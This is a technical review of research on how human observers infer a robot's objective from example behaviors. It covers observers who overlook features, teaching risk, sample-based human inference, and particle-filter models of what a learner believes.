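Huang simulated this kind of mismatch in the highway task. The modeled observers saw the random list and the lists already computed for each observer model, but they considered only four of the car's five features. Some ignored acceleration and others ignored turning. Huang kept the other three features in every case because they are fundamental to driving. The score was the probability an observer assigned to the correct trade-off among the four features they knew about.

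Teaching became much less effective, because that trade-off often failed to produce the path the observer saw. When Huang dropped acceleration from the objective, the optimal path changed in 50 percent of the examples and the strategy in 21 percent. When turning was dropped, the path changed in 50 percent and the strategy in 14 percent. Huang counted any difference in the sequence of states as a change of path, so some changes may be too small for a person to see.

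An exact observer rejects the correct trade-off as soon as one example's path differs from the expected one, so almost no list could teach this observer. If half of all examples have a changed path and the changes are independent, only about 3 percent of five-example lists would have no changed paths. The approximate observers also did worse. The list chosen for each observer model was no longer always the best one for that observer, so even a correct model of how a person updates their beliefs may not help if it includes the wrong features.

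For observers who ignored acceleration, the list chosen using the tolerance update with physical distance was slightly more effective than the others. It had also been the most effective list for the real participants, which Huang takes as a sign that they may have overlooked acceleration too. They watched the car on video, and they would have noticed acceleration much more in a driving simulator that let them feel the forces.

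This is plausible, but the only evidence is that two sets of results resemble each other, and the strategies in that list could also explain its success with people. Asking the participants what they had noticed would have been a more direct test.

Huang also tried the opposite mismatch, in which the car's objective had four features and the observers considered a fifth that the car ignored. Teaching was as effective as when the features matched. One reason may be that an observer with an extra feature can, in principle, still represent the car's objective by giving that feature a weight of zero.

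However, the scoring was lenient. Huang accepted any weight on the extra feature as long as the other weights were in the right proportion, and counted only the most probable of these acceptable objectives. An observer who wrongly believed that the car avoids turning could get a perfect score and still mispredict the car's behavior wherever turning matters. Huang notes that in practice people may need to get the extra weight right as well.

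### What people attend to in their own plans

There is good evidence that people leave things out when they plan for themselves. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people plan with a subset of the objects in front of them, chosen to be useful and small. The value of a subset $c$ is

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the plan a person would make if only the objects in $c$ existed, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real situation, and $|c|$ is the number of objects. Leaving out an obstacle that blocks the route leads to a bad plan, while including an irrelevant one takes effort and gains nothing.

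In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher awareness ratings to the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include. In later experiments, the theory also predicted which obstacles people remembered correctly and which hidden obstacles they chose to uncover with the mouse while planning.

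Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that under this theory a person would first have to plan with all the objects to calculate exactly which ones are worth including. They propose instead that people imagine moving along a route and add an obstacle only when the imagined route is about to run into it. They reanalyzed all nine of Ho and colleagues' planning experiments. In the two where people uncovered obstacles with the mouse, the just-in-time model's predictions correlated with behavior at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the original theory. In the memory experiment they highlight, the two models fit almost equally well.

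If people work this way when they watch a robot, they may miss whatever lies along routes they never imagine, such as the mud that makes a longer route unattractive. These experiments don't show that observers do this, because the participants were choosing their own routes. In a control experiment by Ho and colleagues, 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along a route that someone else had planned, and another 88 looked at the same mazes without planning anything. Neither group's memory fully accounted for what the planners remembered. Planning itself directs attention, so a person who just watches a robot drive past may notice different things from a person who works out what they would do in its place.

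Overlooking a feature is also different from overlooking an object. An observer may see the recharge station but never think that the robot gains anything from it. The maze experiments measured attention to objects and had a fixed, known goal, so they can't show how often people overlook a feature.

### How people read someone else's oversights

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence about observers in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. They showed 100 people the paths of simulated walkers through grids with a pink and a yellow goal. Some of the blocks in the way had notches that a walker could pass through, but not every walker had noticed them. Participants judged whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal it preferred.

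The hard case was a walker who preferred pink but hadn't noticed the notches. This walker could see a way to the pink goal in only one of three grids and went to the yellow goal in the other two. Seventy percent of participants correctly inferred a preference for pink, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the other three cases, 98 or 99 percent were right. A standard inference program that assumed every walker knew about the notches was confident that the walker in the hard case preferred yellow. A program that inferred the walker's preferences and knowledge together got it right:

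$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T),$$

where $R$ is the walker's reward function and $\tilde T$ is the walker's own understanding of which moves are possible. This program's answers correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the standard one, though each correlation rests on only four cases.

So people can allow for what someone else has overlooked. The instructions helped by warning participants that notches are hard to see and that a walker might not be paying attention to them. The participants also knew about the notches when the walker didn't, which is the reverse of the delivery robot's case. To avoid the mistake about mud, an observer would have to suspect a gap in their own knowledge, and the experiment doesn't show that people do this without a warning.

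### Teaching the missing feature first

If an observer may be missing a feature, the robot can point it out before showing any examples. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) worked out which feature to teach first. Their learner wants to perform the task as well as the teacher does. A matrix $A$, which they call the learner's worldview, converts the full list of feature totals into those the learner can see. For a learner who ignores recharging, $A$ keeps the totals for mud and actions and drops the one for recharging.

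Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the feature totals that a policy $\pi$ can expect, and scale the true weights $\theta^*$ to length 1. The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose the learner's policy $\pi_L$ matches the teacher's policy $\pi_T$ as far as the learner can tell, so that $A\mu(\pi_L) = A\mu(\pi_T)$.
2. The difference $v = \mu(\pi_T) - \mu(\pi_L)$ then satisfies $Av = 0$, which means that it is invisible to the learner.
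3. The true reward of the two policies differs by $\theta^{*\top} v$.
4. For a given length of $v$, this difference is largest when $v$ points in whichever invisible direction is closest to $\theta^*$.

The teaching risk is the largest possible difference per unit of length:

$$\rho(A;\theta^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\ \lVert v \rVert \le 1} \theta^{*\top} v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |\theta^{*\top} v| \le \rho(A;\theta^*)\,\lVert v \rVert.$$

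If $A$ only deletes features, the risk is the length of the deleted part of the weight vector divided by the length of the whole vector. The delivery robot's weight vector, (−3, 3.5, −1), has length 4.72. The risk is 3.5/4.72, or 0.74, for a learner who ignores the recharge station, 0.64 for one who ignores mud, and 0.98 for one who ignores both. A teacher with time to explain only one feature to a learner who ignores both should explain recharging, because that lowers the risk to 0.64, while explaining mud lowers it only to 0.74.

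The result also covers imperfect copying. For a worldview that only deletes features, if the visible totals differ by less than $\varepsilon$, the difference in reward is less than $\varepsilon + \rho D$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. The visible features contribute less than $\varepsilon$ to this difference, and the invisible features contribute at most $\rho D$.

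Haug and colleagues also prove that whenever the risk is above zero, the teacher's best behavior looks suboptimal to the learner under every objective the learner can express. The three-action detour looks this way to the observer who ignores the station. The proof assumes that feature totals can vary smoothly, which isn't true of a robot with a few distinct routes. Examples A and B make sense to the same observer because neither involves the station.

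Under such a mismatch, the best behavior may not be the best one to demonstrate. In one of their examples, five cells in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 point, and the learner can recognize only the middle cell. The best policy moves to the right end and stays among the last two cells, but to this learner it looks the same as moving to the left end, which is the worst policy. A teacher can limit the possible damage by alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right. A robot that shows only its real behavior can't make that choice, so it has more reason to explain the feature the learner overlooks.

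Haug and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly teaches whichever available feature lowers the risk most, then lets the learner practice. In 100 simulated grid tasks with 70 teachable features, the learners, which were all programs, did significantly better than with randomly chosen features and almost as well as with a much slower method that simulates the learner's progress for every possible feature. The researchers suggest that teaching a feature to a person could mean making them aware that some quantity matters.

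A low teaching risk is less reassuring for an observer who has to predict the robot than for a learner who has to do its job. A learner who ignores a minor feature loses little reward, but an observer who ignores it can still expect the wrong path. With the weights of Huang's car, the risk of ignoring acceleration is below 0.002, and it is still below 0.1 without closeness, which inflates the total because it is on a different scale. Yet ignoring acceleration changed the optimal path in half the examples. Teaching risk also depends on units, since counting mud in half squares instead of whole ones would halve its weight and could change which feature seems most urgent.

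Once the observer knows that recharging counts toward the delivery robot's objective, the confusing examples become useful, even if the observer isn't told how much a recharge is worth. The three-action detour shows that it is worth at least 3 points. If the robot passes up a station that would take four extra actions to reach, the observer learns that a recharge is worth at most 4.

### Choosing examples that depend on few features

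A robot that can't explain a feature can try to avoid examples in which that feature affects its path. To check an example, it can delete the feature from its own objective and plan again. If its path stays the same, an observer who overlooks the feature will still find the example consistent with the correct trade-off among the other features. In Huang's simulations, half of the examples would have passed this check for acceleration, and half for turning. But the observer learns nothing about the overlooked feature from such examples, and so will still mispredict the robot when that feature affects its path.

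*Reasoning about Counterfactuals* describes a way to introduce features gradually. The delivery robot first shows examples that involve only mud and actions, then only recharging and actions, and finally all three. In the user study, this ordering had no significant effect on how often people predicted the best path (p = .18) or on how much mental effort they reported.

More encouragingly, among people who saw examples chosen to contradict their likely expectations, those introduced to the features gradually found the best path in 91 percent of the easy tests, compared with 75 percent for the others. This was one of many comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. The study also can't show whether gradual introduction helps people who overlook a feature, because the researchers told everyone what the features were, and each task had only three.

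Visual clutter can also lead people to attribute the robot's behavior to the wrong cause, such as a patch of mud that the robot would never have crossed. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes choosing examples with as little irrelevant mud as possible and keeping consecutive examples alike, so that whatever changed the robot's behavior stands out. People taught this way did better on difficult tests than people who saw deliberately cluttered and dissimilar examples. The benefit over ordinary examples is probably smaller, since those fall between the two extremes.

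### Asking what the person noticed

The robot can also find out what the observer is missing. If the person gives an answer $a$ to a question about the examples, the robot can update its estimate of which features they use:

$$P(S \mid a, \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto P(S)\,P(a \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n, S).$$

Suppose the delivery robot has shown the five-action detour and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the person ignored the station. It asks the person whether it would take the same detour around one mud square if there were no station. The detour would then make sense only at a mud cost of 6, to which the soft observer gives a probability of 0.56 if they ignored the station and 0.23 if they counted it. If people say yes with those probabilities, a yes raises the chance that the person ignored the station to 71 percent. Asking the person why the robot took the detour might directly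 reveal whether they ignored the station.

People can answer open questions of this kind. In *Can you see how I learn?*, participants described learning robots in their own words, and some concluded that the robot had no goal. An observer might well say the same about a detour that nothing they noticed can explain, and the robot could use that answer as a cue to point out the missing feature.

A person's own behavior can also reveal what they attend to. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate this from how someone drives, using a similar sum over the subsets of objects the driver might have in mind. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated drivers in a simple grid world. It recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked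 car is so large that the drivers mostly attended to parked cars whatever their tendency.

Two user studies address the reverse problem, where the robot is unsure about a feature and a person teaches it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm either showed people what it had learned so far or named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the person or a laptop, before they gave it new demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people answered ten questions about their preferences for each of two tasks, and the robot adapted later questions to their earlier answers. Researchers could adapt the robot-arm study to observers by showing two groups the same examples, naming the feature beforehand to only one group, and comparing how well each group predicts the robot's behavior.

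## Modeling an observer who holds only a few guesses at a time

The observers described so far keep track of every candidate objective at once. In the driving task, Huang and colleagues gave each modeled observer 1,000 candidates and updated them all after every example. A real passenger probably has only one or two guesses about the car's objective, and looks for another when those stop explaining what the car does. Some psychologists have made this idea precise by proposing that people approximate Bayesian inference with a few samples, which are guesses drawn at random, with more probable guesses drawn more often.

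### Why a few guesses might be enough

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) starts from an experiment in which researchers told people that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked how long it would bake in total. The median answer was close to that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. If each person had weighed all the possible baking times, they should all have given roughly that answer. But their answers were spread out in the same way as the ideal reasoner's uncertainty, as if each person had drawn one or a few baking times at random.

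Studies of how people sort objects into categories support the same conclusion. An ideal reasoner would classify each new object by averaging over all the rules that might separate two categories. People's answers, averaged together, matched the ideal reasoner's almost perfectly. But when more than 100 people each classified seven test objects, each person's answers looked as though they had picked one or a few rules and applied them throughout.

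Vul and colleagues show that deciding this way loses surprisingly little accuracy. Suppose a person must choose between two options, and the better one is right with probability $p$. The person draws an odd number of guesses, $k$, and goes with the majority. If $q$ is the probability that the majority favors the better option, the person is right with probability

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

With a single guess, $q$ equals $p$. If $p$ is 0.7, the person is right 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for someone who always takes the better option. The middle column of the table averages this formula over all values of $p$ from 0.5 to 1. The formula leaves out the chance that the guesses don't include the truth. The last column shows how often this would happen with a random set of guesses if the truth had a prior probability of 0.2.

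| Guesses held | Right answers in a two-way choice | Chance that the truth is not among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 51% |
| 5 | 71.4% | 33% |
| 11 | 73.1% | 9% |
| 21 | 73.9% | 1% |
| All | 75.0% | 0% |

A coin toss would be right half the time, so the first guess provides two thirds of the possible improvement. Drawing more guesses also takes time that the person could spend on the next decision. Vul and colleagues calculate that, if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one guess per decision gains the most over time whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a guess. They speculate that a ratio near ten is reasonable for most experiments. Ho and Griffiths use the term "resource rationality" for the general idea that people decide as well as they can given the time and effort that thinking takes.

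The argument depends on Vul and colleagues' assumption that each guess is an independent draw from the correct posterior. They acknowledge that producing even one such guess may take a lot of calculation. A person watching a robot must still find a plausible objective before settling on it.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei drew a different conclusion from the predictions about everyday events. Their heuristic, in which each person has only a small sample, also accounted for the averages. They argued that if two samples per person are enough to explain the data, the explanation is no longer Bayesian inference in any useful sense. Someone who has baked only a few cakes would also give an answer that looks like a random draw. Vul and colleagues replied that two guesses by the same person are less alike the more time passes between them, which suggests that people reuse earlier guesses and then forget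 them. If the guesses varied because of a fixed gap in each person's knowledge, the delay shouldn't matter.

Averages have misled researchers about animals too. In *The pigeon as particle filter*, Daw and Courville discuss evidence that the smooth learning curves in conditioning experiments are artifacts of averaging over subjects.

It is unclear how far the evidence for sampling applies to people who watch robots. Vul and colleagues limit their claim to decisions about what is likely to be true. They note that people seem to use many more samples, or the whole distribution, for graded judgments such as how likely one thing is to have caused another. Participants gave graded ratings in the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues. In the driving experiment, participants chose one of four paths, which is closer to the decisions Vul and colleagues describe.

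People may also consider more guesses when more is at stake. Across 25 earlier studies, Vul and colleagues found that people behaved as if they used more samples when a better decision was worth more money (r = 0.61). A passenger whose safety depends on predicting a car might therefore consider more possibilities than an online participant does. But someone who draws few guesses can easily miss a rare but dangerous possibility. If there is a one in six chance that a car's objective makes it cut in recklessly, a passenger who draws one guess has a five in six chance of not considering it.

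### Keeping a guess until the evidence goes against it

*Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014) proposed a simple way for a learner to update a single guess. The learner draws a first guess from the prior. After each observation, they keep the guess with probability equal to the likelihood of that observation under it. Otherwise, they draw a new guess from the posterior given all observations so far. This draw may return the same guess.

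A large group of such learners behaves exactly like one ideal Bayesian. Suppose that before an example, the share of people who hold objective $\theta$ equals the Bayesian belief $b(\theta)$. Let $L(\theta)$ be the likelihood of the example, and $b'(\theta)$ the Bayesian belief after it. The share of people who keep their guess is

$$Z = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,L(\theta).$$

By Bayes' rule, the share who already held $\theta$ and keep it is $b(\theta)L(\theta) = Z\,b'(\theta)$. Everyone else, a share of $1-Z$, draws $\theta$ with probability $b'(\theta)$. Adding the two groups gives

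$$Z\,b'(\theta) + (1-Z)\,b'(\theta) = b'(\theta).$$

The delivery robot takes two extra actions to avoid one mud square in example A and crosses mud to save four actions in example B. After seeing both, the soft observer with $\lambda = 1$ assigns probability 0.39 to the true mud cost of 3. If people each hold one guess and update it in this way, 39 percent of them hold the true cost after both examples, 24 percent think mud costs 1.5, and another 24 percent think it costs 4.5. A robot that has to show everyone the same list of examples, without seeing how they respond, can therefore maximize the share of people who reach the right answer by planning for the soft observer.

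The soft observer hedges its predictions, while a person whose only guess is 4.5 fully expects the robot to take a four-action detour around mud. This difference could help explain why people in the driving experiment who had seen only one strategy expected the car to repeat it, though Huang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

Bonawitz and colleagues tested whether people stick with their guesses as the rule predicts. In their first experiment, 37 preschoolers and 60 adults guessed how red and yellow blocks would make one another light up, watched one collision, and guessed again. Two of the 15 children whose first guess fit the collision changed it, as did three of the 20 adults in the same position. If people drew a fresh guess each time, 42 percent of these children and 62 percent of these adults should have changed theirs. The rule predicts that nobody would, since the evidence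 fit their guess perfectly, so the few who did may have suspected that the blocks were unreliable or simply forgotten.

The next experiment made the evidence uncertain. A red block set off a machine on five trials out of six, a green one on three, and a blue one on one. Participants then guessed the color of an unmarked block as they watched what it did on four trials. The win-stay rule fitted the 60 adults' guesses much better than fresh guessing did, but fresh guessing fitted the 40 children's better. Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that the children took the repeated questions as a hint that they had been wrong. When another 40 children heard each question from a new experimenter, the win-stay rule fitted their guesses better than fresh guessing did. A robot that keeps asking people what they expect could also unintentionally suggest that their earlier answers were wrong.

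The rule requires an observer to remember all the earlier evidence, because a new guess has to fit all of it. In a follow-up, 20 adults watched an unmarked block set off the machine eight times and then fail twice. More than 90 percent still thought the block was red. If they had based new guesses on the last few trials alone, they would often have switched to green or blue.

These experiments involve blocks and machines, not an agent with goals. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to studying how people read goals from behavior. It models how people look at a single frozen moment, such as a comic panel, and infer what the characters have done and will do next. Its algorithm draws on path tracing, a technique for rendering computer graphics. Using only a small number of samples, the algorithm made inferences that correlated well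 with human intuitions in a variety of domains. This makes it plausible that people could read behavior with a few samples, but other methods might produce the same answers.

### When the right guess is missing

A person using the win-stay rule can always replace a bad guess with a good one, because each new guess comes from the full posterior. A particle filter assumes less. It starts with a limited set of guesses, called particles, and gives each a weight. New evidence raises or lowers the weights, and the filter occasionally redraws the set, copying guesses with high weights and dropping those with low weights. With enough particles, it can approximate exact Bayesian inference as closely as needed.

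A particle filter with very few particles may come closer to how people make inferences. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010), in *Rational approximations to rational models*, applied the idea to category learning, where the learner has to work out which objects belong together. Ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways, too many to check one by one. In their study, a filter with a single particle described people's inferences well across several existing datasets.

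Unlike the soft observer, an observer with a few fixed guesses may be unable to learn the true cost from any example the robot chooses. Suppose someone watching the delivery robot starts with five guesses, each drawn independently from the five possible mud costs. The chance that none of them is the true cost is $0.8^5$, or 33 percent. If observers can only reweight and copy the guesses they have, no example can teach the true cost to that third of them.

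More examples can make an observer with only a few guesses more confident in a wrong one. For example, an observer's five guesses for the cost of mud might be 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 6. If they judge examples as the soft observer does, their belief that mud costs 1.5 rises from 40 to 56 percent after A and B, and to 65 percent after three showings of each. That guess is wrong, because a robot with that mud cost would have driven straight through the mud in A. A strict observer with the same guesses would reject all of them after seeing A and B once and have to look for new ones, so a clear contradiction can be more useful than a mild one.

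The one-third of observers who start without the true objective among their guesses is a worst-case figure when objectives can take any value, because a wrong guess can still be close enough to produce the same behavior in the situations the observer will meet. For example, a person who thinks that mud costs 2.9 will predict almost everything that the delivery robot does.

Exact and soft observers reach the same belief whatever order the examples come in, but an observer who redraws their guesses between examples may not. Suppose a soft observer holds one guess for each of the five mud costs and redraws all five after the first example. If the robot starts with A, the redraw has a 22 percent chance of dropping the true cost. If it starts by crossing three mud squares to save ten actions, the chance is 14 percent, because this example leaves fewer other costs plausible. Starting with an example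 that has no mud would be worst, because the observer would learn nothing from it and a redraw would still drop the true cost 33 percent of the time.

A robot teaching someone who holds only a few guesses at a time should begin with clear examples and leave out uninformative ones. This advice assumes that people lose good guesses at random, and the worked example has them redraw their guesses more often than a well-designed filter would.

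### Teaching people who switch rules

Singla and colleagues assumed a learner who keeps one rule for sorting images until an example contradicts it. This learner closely resembles the win-stay learner. The researchers tested their teaching method on online workers, who saw an image, answered, and then learned the correct label.

Each rule $h$ gives an image $x$ a score $h(x)$. The sign of the score is the label, and its size is the rule's confidence. The correct label $y$ is 1 or −1. After $t$ images, a worker who switches draws rule $h$ with probability

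$$P_t(h) \propto P_0(h) \prod_{s:\ h \text{ wrong on } x_s} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha h(x_s) y_s}},$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $\alpha$ sets how severely a mistake counts. With $\alpha = 2$, a rule that is wrong with a confidence of 1 keeps 12 percent of its weight, while one that is wrong with a confidence of only 0.1 keeps 45 percent. A rule that gives the right label keeps all its weight. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the worker becomes an exact learner who never returns to a rule that has failed. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018) uses the same learner and calls that extreme case unrealistic.

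For a set of images $A$, the quantity that the teacher greedily increases is

$$F(A) = \sum_h \big(P_0(h) - Q(h \mid A)\big)\,\mathrm{err}(h).$$

$Q(h \mid A)$ is the rule's remaining weight before rescaling, and $\mathrm{err}(h)$ is the share of images it gets wrong. The teacher stops once $F$ is high enough to guarantee the target error. In simulation, the method produced lessons that began with easy images and moved to harder ones, although nobody programmed that order. The set cover teacher, which assumes exact learners, began with hard images.

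Singla and colleagues estimated the candidate rules for the butterfly task from people instead of inventing them. They asked 60 workers to label 160 images, then used software to infer a map of the images and the dividing line each worker seemed to be using. The teacher planned for 15 of these lines plus the best available one. A robot's designer could do something similar by collecting people's early guesses about the robot and making sure the lesson contradicts the common wrong ones.

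The experiments involved 780 workers who classified artificial insects, 300 who classified butterflies and moths, and 520 who looked for an endangered woodpecker. Workers taught by the new method classified new images significantly better than untaught workers in all three tasks. They also did better than workers taught by set cover, and the difference was significant for the insects (p = 0.05) and the woodpeckers (p = 0.002). They did significantly better than workers taught with random images for the insects (p = 0.05), but the difference was not quite significant for the woodpeckers (p = 0.07). For the butterflies, Singla and colleagues describe the new method as better than both alternatives but report no significance test for these comparisons.

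The driving experiment attempted the same kind of comparison, between examples chosen for an exact learner and examples chosen for an approximate one, but with far fewer participants. However, these p-values come from comparing group averages at matching lesson lengths. The 780 workers in the insect experiment were split into 13 groups of 60, which fits one untaught group and four lesson lengths for each of the three methods. The test would therefore compare only four pairs of averages.

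The results support planning for learners who make mistakes, but they do not show that workers hold one rule at a time. Singla and colleagues prove that the chance of a worker holding a given rule after $t$ images is exactly $P_t(h)$, whether or not the worker has just switched. Their method would choose the same images for a worker who kept every rule in mind and weighted each by $P_t(h)$. To tell these two kinds of worker apart, researchers would have to examine each worker's sequence of answers, as Bonawitz and colleagues did.

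The method was also robust to errors in $\alpha$. In simulations with learners whose true value was 1, 2 or 3, a teacher that assumed any value from 1 to 5 did as well as one that used the true value. This is encouraging for robot designers, who have no measurement of how severely people treat a mismatch.

### Tracking what one person believes

Singla and colleagues fix the lesson in advance, so they do not use what a crowd worker's wrong answer reveals about the worker's current rule. Lee and colleagues use such information to update a particle filter while the person is learning. Each particle is a set of reward weights that the person might believe the robot has.

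The filter works with the half-space constraints that an exact observer would infer from an example. For a constraint with direction $\mu$, scaled to length 1, each guess $\theta$ has its weight multiplied by a factor proportional to

$$f(\theta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mu^{\top}\theta \ge 0,\\ e^{\kappa\,\mu^{\top}\theta} & \text{if } \mu^{\top}\theta < 0.\end{cases}$$

This has the same partly soft form as the update in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly an inconsistent guess loses weight. Example A implies that mud costs at least twice as much as an action. Suppose $\kappa$ is 10, and two guesses have the right values for actions and recharging but the wrong mud cost. The guess that puts the mud cost at 1.5 keeps 57 percent of its weight, and the guess that puts it at 0.5 keeps 16 percent.

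The filter then goes through the following steps:

1. Draw a set of guesses from the prior.
2. After each example or wrong test answer, work out the constraints and multiply the weights.
3. If the total weight has fallen below a threshold, reset the filter.
4. Otherwise, rescale the weights to sum to one and calculate how many guesses still matter.
5. If that number is too low, redraw the guesses in proportion to their weights.

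The number in step 4 is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the rescaled weight of guess $i$. Five equally weighted guesses have an effective size of 5. If these guesses are the five mud costs and we apply the soft observer's factors, the size falls only to 4.3 after example A. It falls to 1.1 after the two examples with three mud squares, because nearly all the weight is then on the true cost. Redrawing only when the effective size is low avoids unnecessary redraws, which can lose a good guess. Lee and colleagues also adjust the number of particles when they redraw.

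The reset in step 3 handles people who seem to have learned something but then answer as if they hadn't. Someone watches example A, and the robot concludes that they now think mud costs at least 2. In a test, they send the robot through mud when a two-action detour was available, which suggests that they think mud costs at most 2. An exact model then rules out almost every belief this person could hold. The filter can shift weight back toward the lower costs, and if none of its guesses can account for the conflict, it starts again.

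The robot also uses the particles to predict what the person expects. It draws a set that favors the heavier guesses, then picks a few that are far apart by repeatedly adding the guess farthest from those already picked. Guesses that are close together would mostly produce the same path, so spreading them out covers more of what the person might be thinking. For each candidate example, the robot plans a path under each selected guess and compares it with the path it would actually take. If one guess is that mud carries a penalty of 6, the person may expect a four-action detour around one mud square and would then be surprised to see the robot drive through it.

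The earlier method, from *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also sampled possible beliefs to predict what people would expect. But it assumed exact inference, so each example permanently ruled out every inconsistent weight, and the robot chose the example that shrank the remaining region the most. People taught this way did better on hard tests than people taught with an older exact method, but worse on easy ones. They also viewed the examples slightly more often (1.23 times on average, compared with 1.15) and took longer to answer the test questions. Because the older method also assumed exact inference, the study doesn't show whether that assumption caused the poor results on easy tests.

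The same study does provide some evidence that a model of beliefs is useful. The researchers rated a test as harder when fewer of the weights a person might believe in led to the correct path. People found the best path in 86 percent of the tests rated easy, 71 percent of the medium ones and 40 percent of the hard ones. The researchers assumed only that people had learned whether each feature was good or bad, so the rating did not require an accurate picture of any individual's beliefs.

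### The 2024 teaching study

Lee and colleagues took the poor results on easy tests as a sign that the 2022 lessons had moved on too quickly. Their new method splits the lesson into small batches of examples and tests the person after each one. They taught 206 people two grid tasks, the delivery task and a harder one in which the robot could pick up a skateboard to travel more efficiently. One group watched a fixed list of examples chosen with the 2022 method. A partial-feedback group also took tests and saw the correct answer whenever they were wrong. When people in a full-feedback group were wrong, they saw the correct answer and an extra example, then took another test, with more tests if they were still wrong.

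In the final tests, the average regret of people's answers was 0.42 for the fixed list, 0.29 for partial feedback and 0.24 for full feedback. Only the difference between full feedback and the fixed list was significant (p = 0.027). It came mostly from the skateboard task, where average regret was 0.33 with full feedback and 0.62 without it. The median number of examples and tests was the same in each group, so full feedback did not lead to lower regret simply because the typical person saw more material.

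People did not notice the benefit, and their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ between groups (p = 0.41). In the skateboard task, people who got partial feedback found the teaching less usable than people who only watched examples did, and some asked for more examples to clear up their confusion. People may be frustrated when they are told they are wrong but given no further help.

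The researchers removed two people from the full-feedback group. One passed every test during the lesson, so never needed the extra teaching, and the other needed an unusually large number of attempts. Removing the first probably made full feedback look slightly worse, and removing the second probably made it look slightly better. With 68 people left in each group, neither exclusion is likely to have changed the overall result.

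Full feedback combined the particle filter with tests, corrections and extra examples, so its advantage over the fixed list can't be attributed to the filter alone. Comparing full with partial feedback comes closer to isolating the filter's effect, since the filter was mainly used to choose the extra examples and tests, but the difference between the two was small and not statistically significant. A direct test would give two groups the same amount of testing and extra teaching, but use the filter to choose the material for only one of them.

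### A tool for the teacher or a theory of the learner

Even a direct test would not show that people think in samples, since a robot can use a particle filter simply because it cannot calculate the exact belief over continuous weights. A filter used for this purpose should have as many particles as the computer can handle, so that it doesn't miss what the person believes. As a theory of the mind, a particle filter is interesting when it has few particles, because it then predicts particular mistakes.

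Lloyd, Sanborn and colleagues (2019) tested the theory by asking whether people with more working memory behave as if they have more particles. Varying the number of particles in a single model reproduced two experimental findings, that people with more working memory learn categories faster and are better at switching between strategies. When the researchers fitted the model to individuals, people with more working memory had more particles in the strategy-switching task, but not in category learning. A robot therefore can't yet use a memory test to decide how many guesses to attribute to someone.

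The two uses are easy to confuse because the same set of particles can describe very different people. If half the weight is on a mud penalty of 1.5 and half on 4.5, the person may be torn between the two, or they may be sure of one and the robot doesn't know which. Suppose the robot asks whether it would take a three-action detour around one mud square. A person who is sure will answer according to their guess, so the robot learns which mistake to correct. A person who is torn may answer either way, and if the robot treats that answer as a firm belief, it would correct a mistake they haven't made. A second question that separates the same two penalties would help, since a person who is sure should answer consistently.

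## Fitting and comparing observer models with data from people

Huang and colleagues had to guess the tolerance $\tau$ and the rate $\lambda$ in their observer models, but a researcher could instead estimate these values from data from people. The researcher shows people examples of the robot's behavior, asks what it will do in new situations, and looks for the observer model and parameter values that make the people's answers most probable.

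### From beliefs to predicted answers

An observer model produces a belief over objectives, while people give answers. To connect the two, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Show each person a list of examples, then ask them to predict the robot's path in new situations or to rate several possible paths.
2. Pick a value for each parameter of the model and compute the modeled observer's belief after those examples.
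3. For each possible answer, add up the belief in all the objectives under which that answer is the robot's best path.
4. Apply a response rule, which sets how often a person with that belief would give each answer.
5. Try other parameter values and keep those that make the real answers most probable, for each person or for a whole group.
6. Compare models on answers that played no part in the fitting, or penalize each model for its number of parameters.

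Step 3 gives answer $a$ in test situation $t$ the probability

$$q_t(a;\lambda) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n;\lambda)\;\mathbb{1}\left[a \text{ is the best path in situation } t \text{ under } \theta\right].$$

A simple response rule assumes that people guess on a share $\varepsilon$ of the questions, each of which has $K$ options. The likelihood of person $i$'s answers $y_{i1},\dots,y_{iT}$ is then

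$$L_i(\lambda,\varepsilon) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,q_t(y_{it};\lambda) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\right].$$

Strict models need the guess rate because an exact observer who is certain of the robot's objective is also certain of its path. Without guessing, one mistake by a real person would reduce the model's likelihood to zero.

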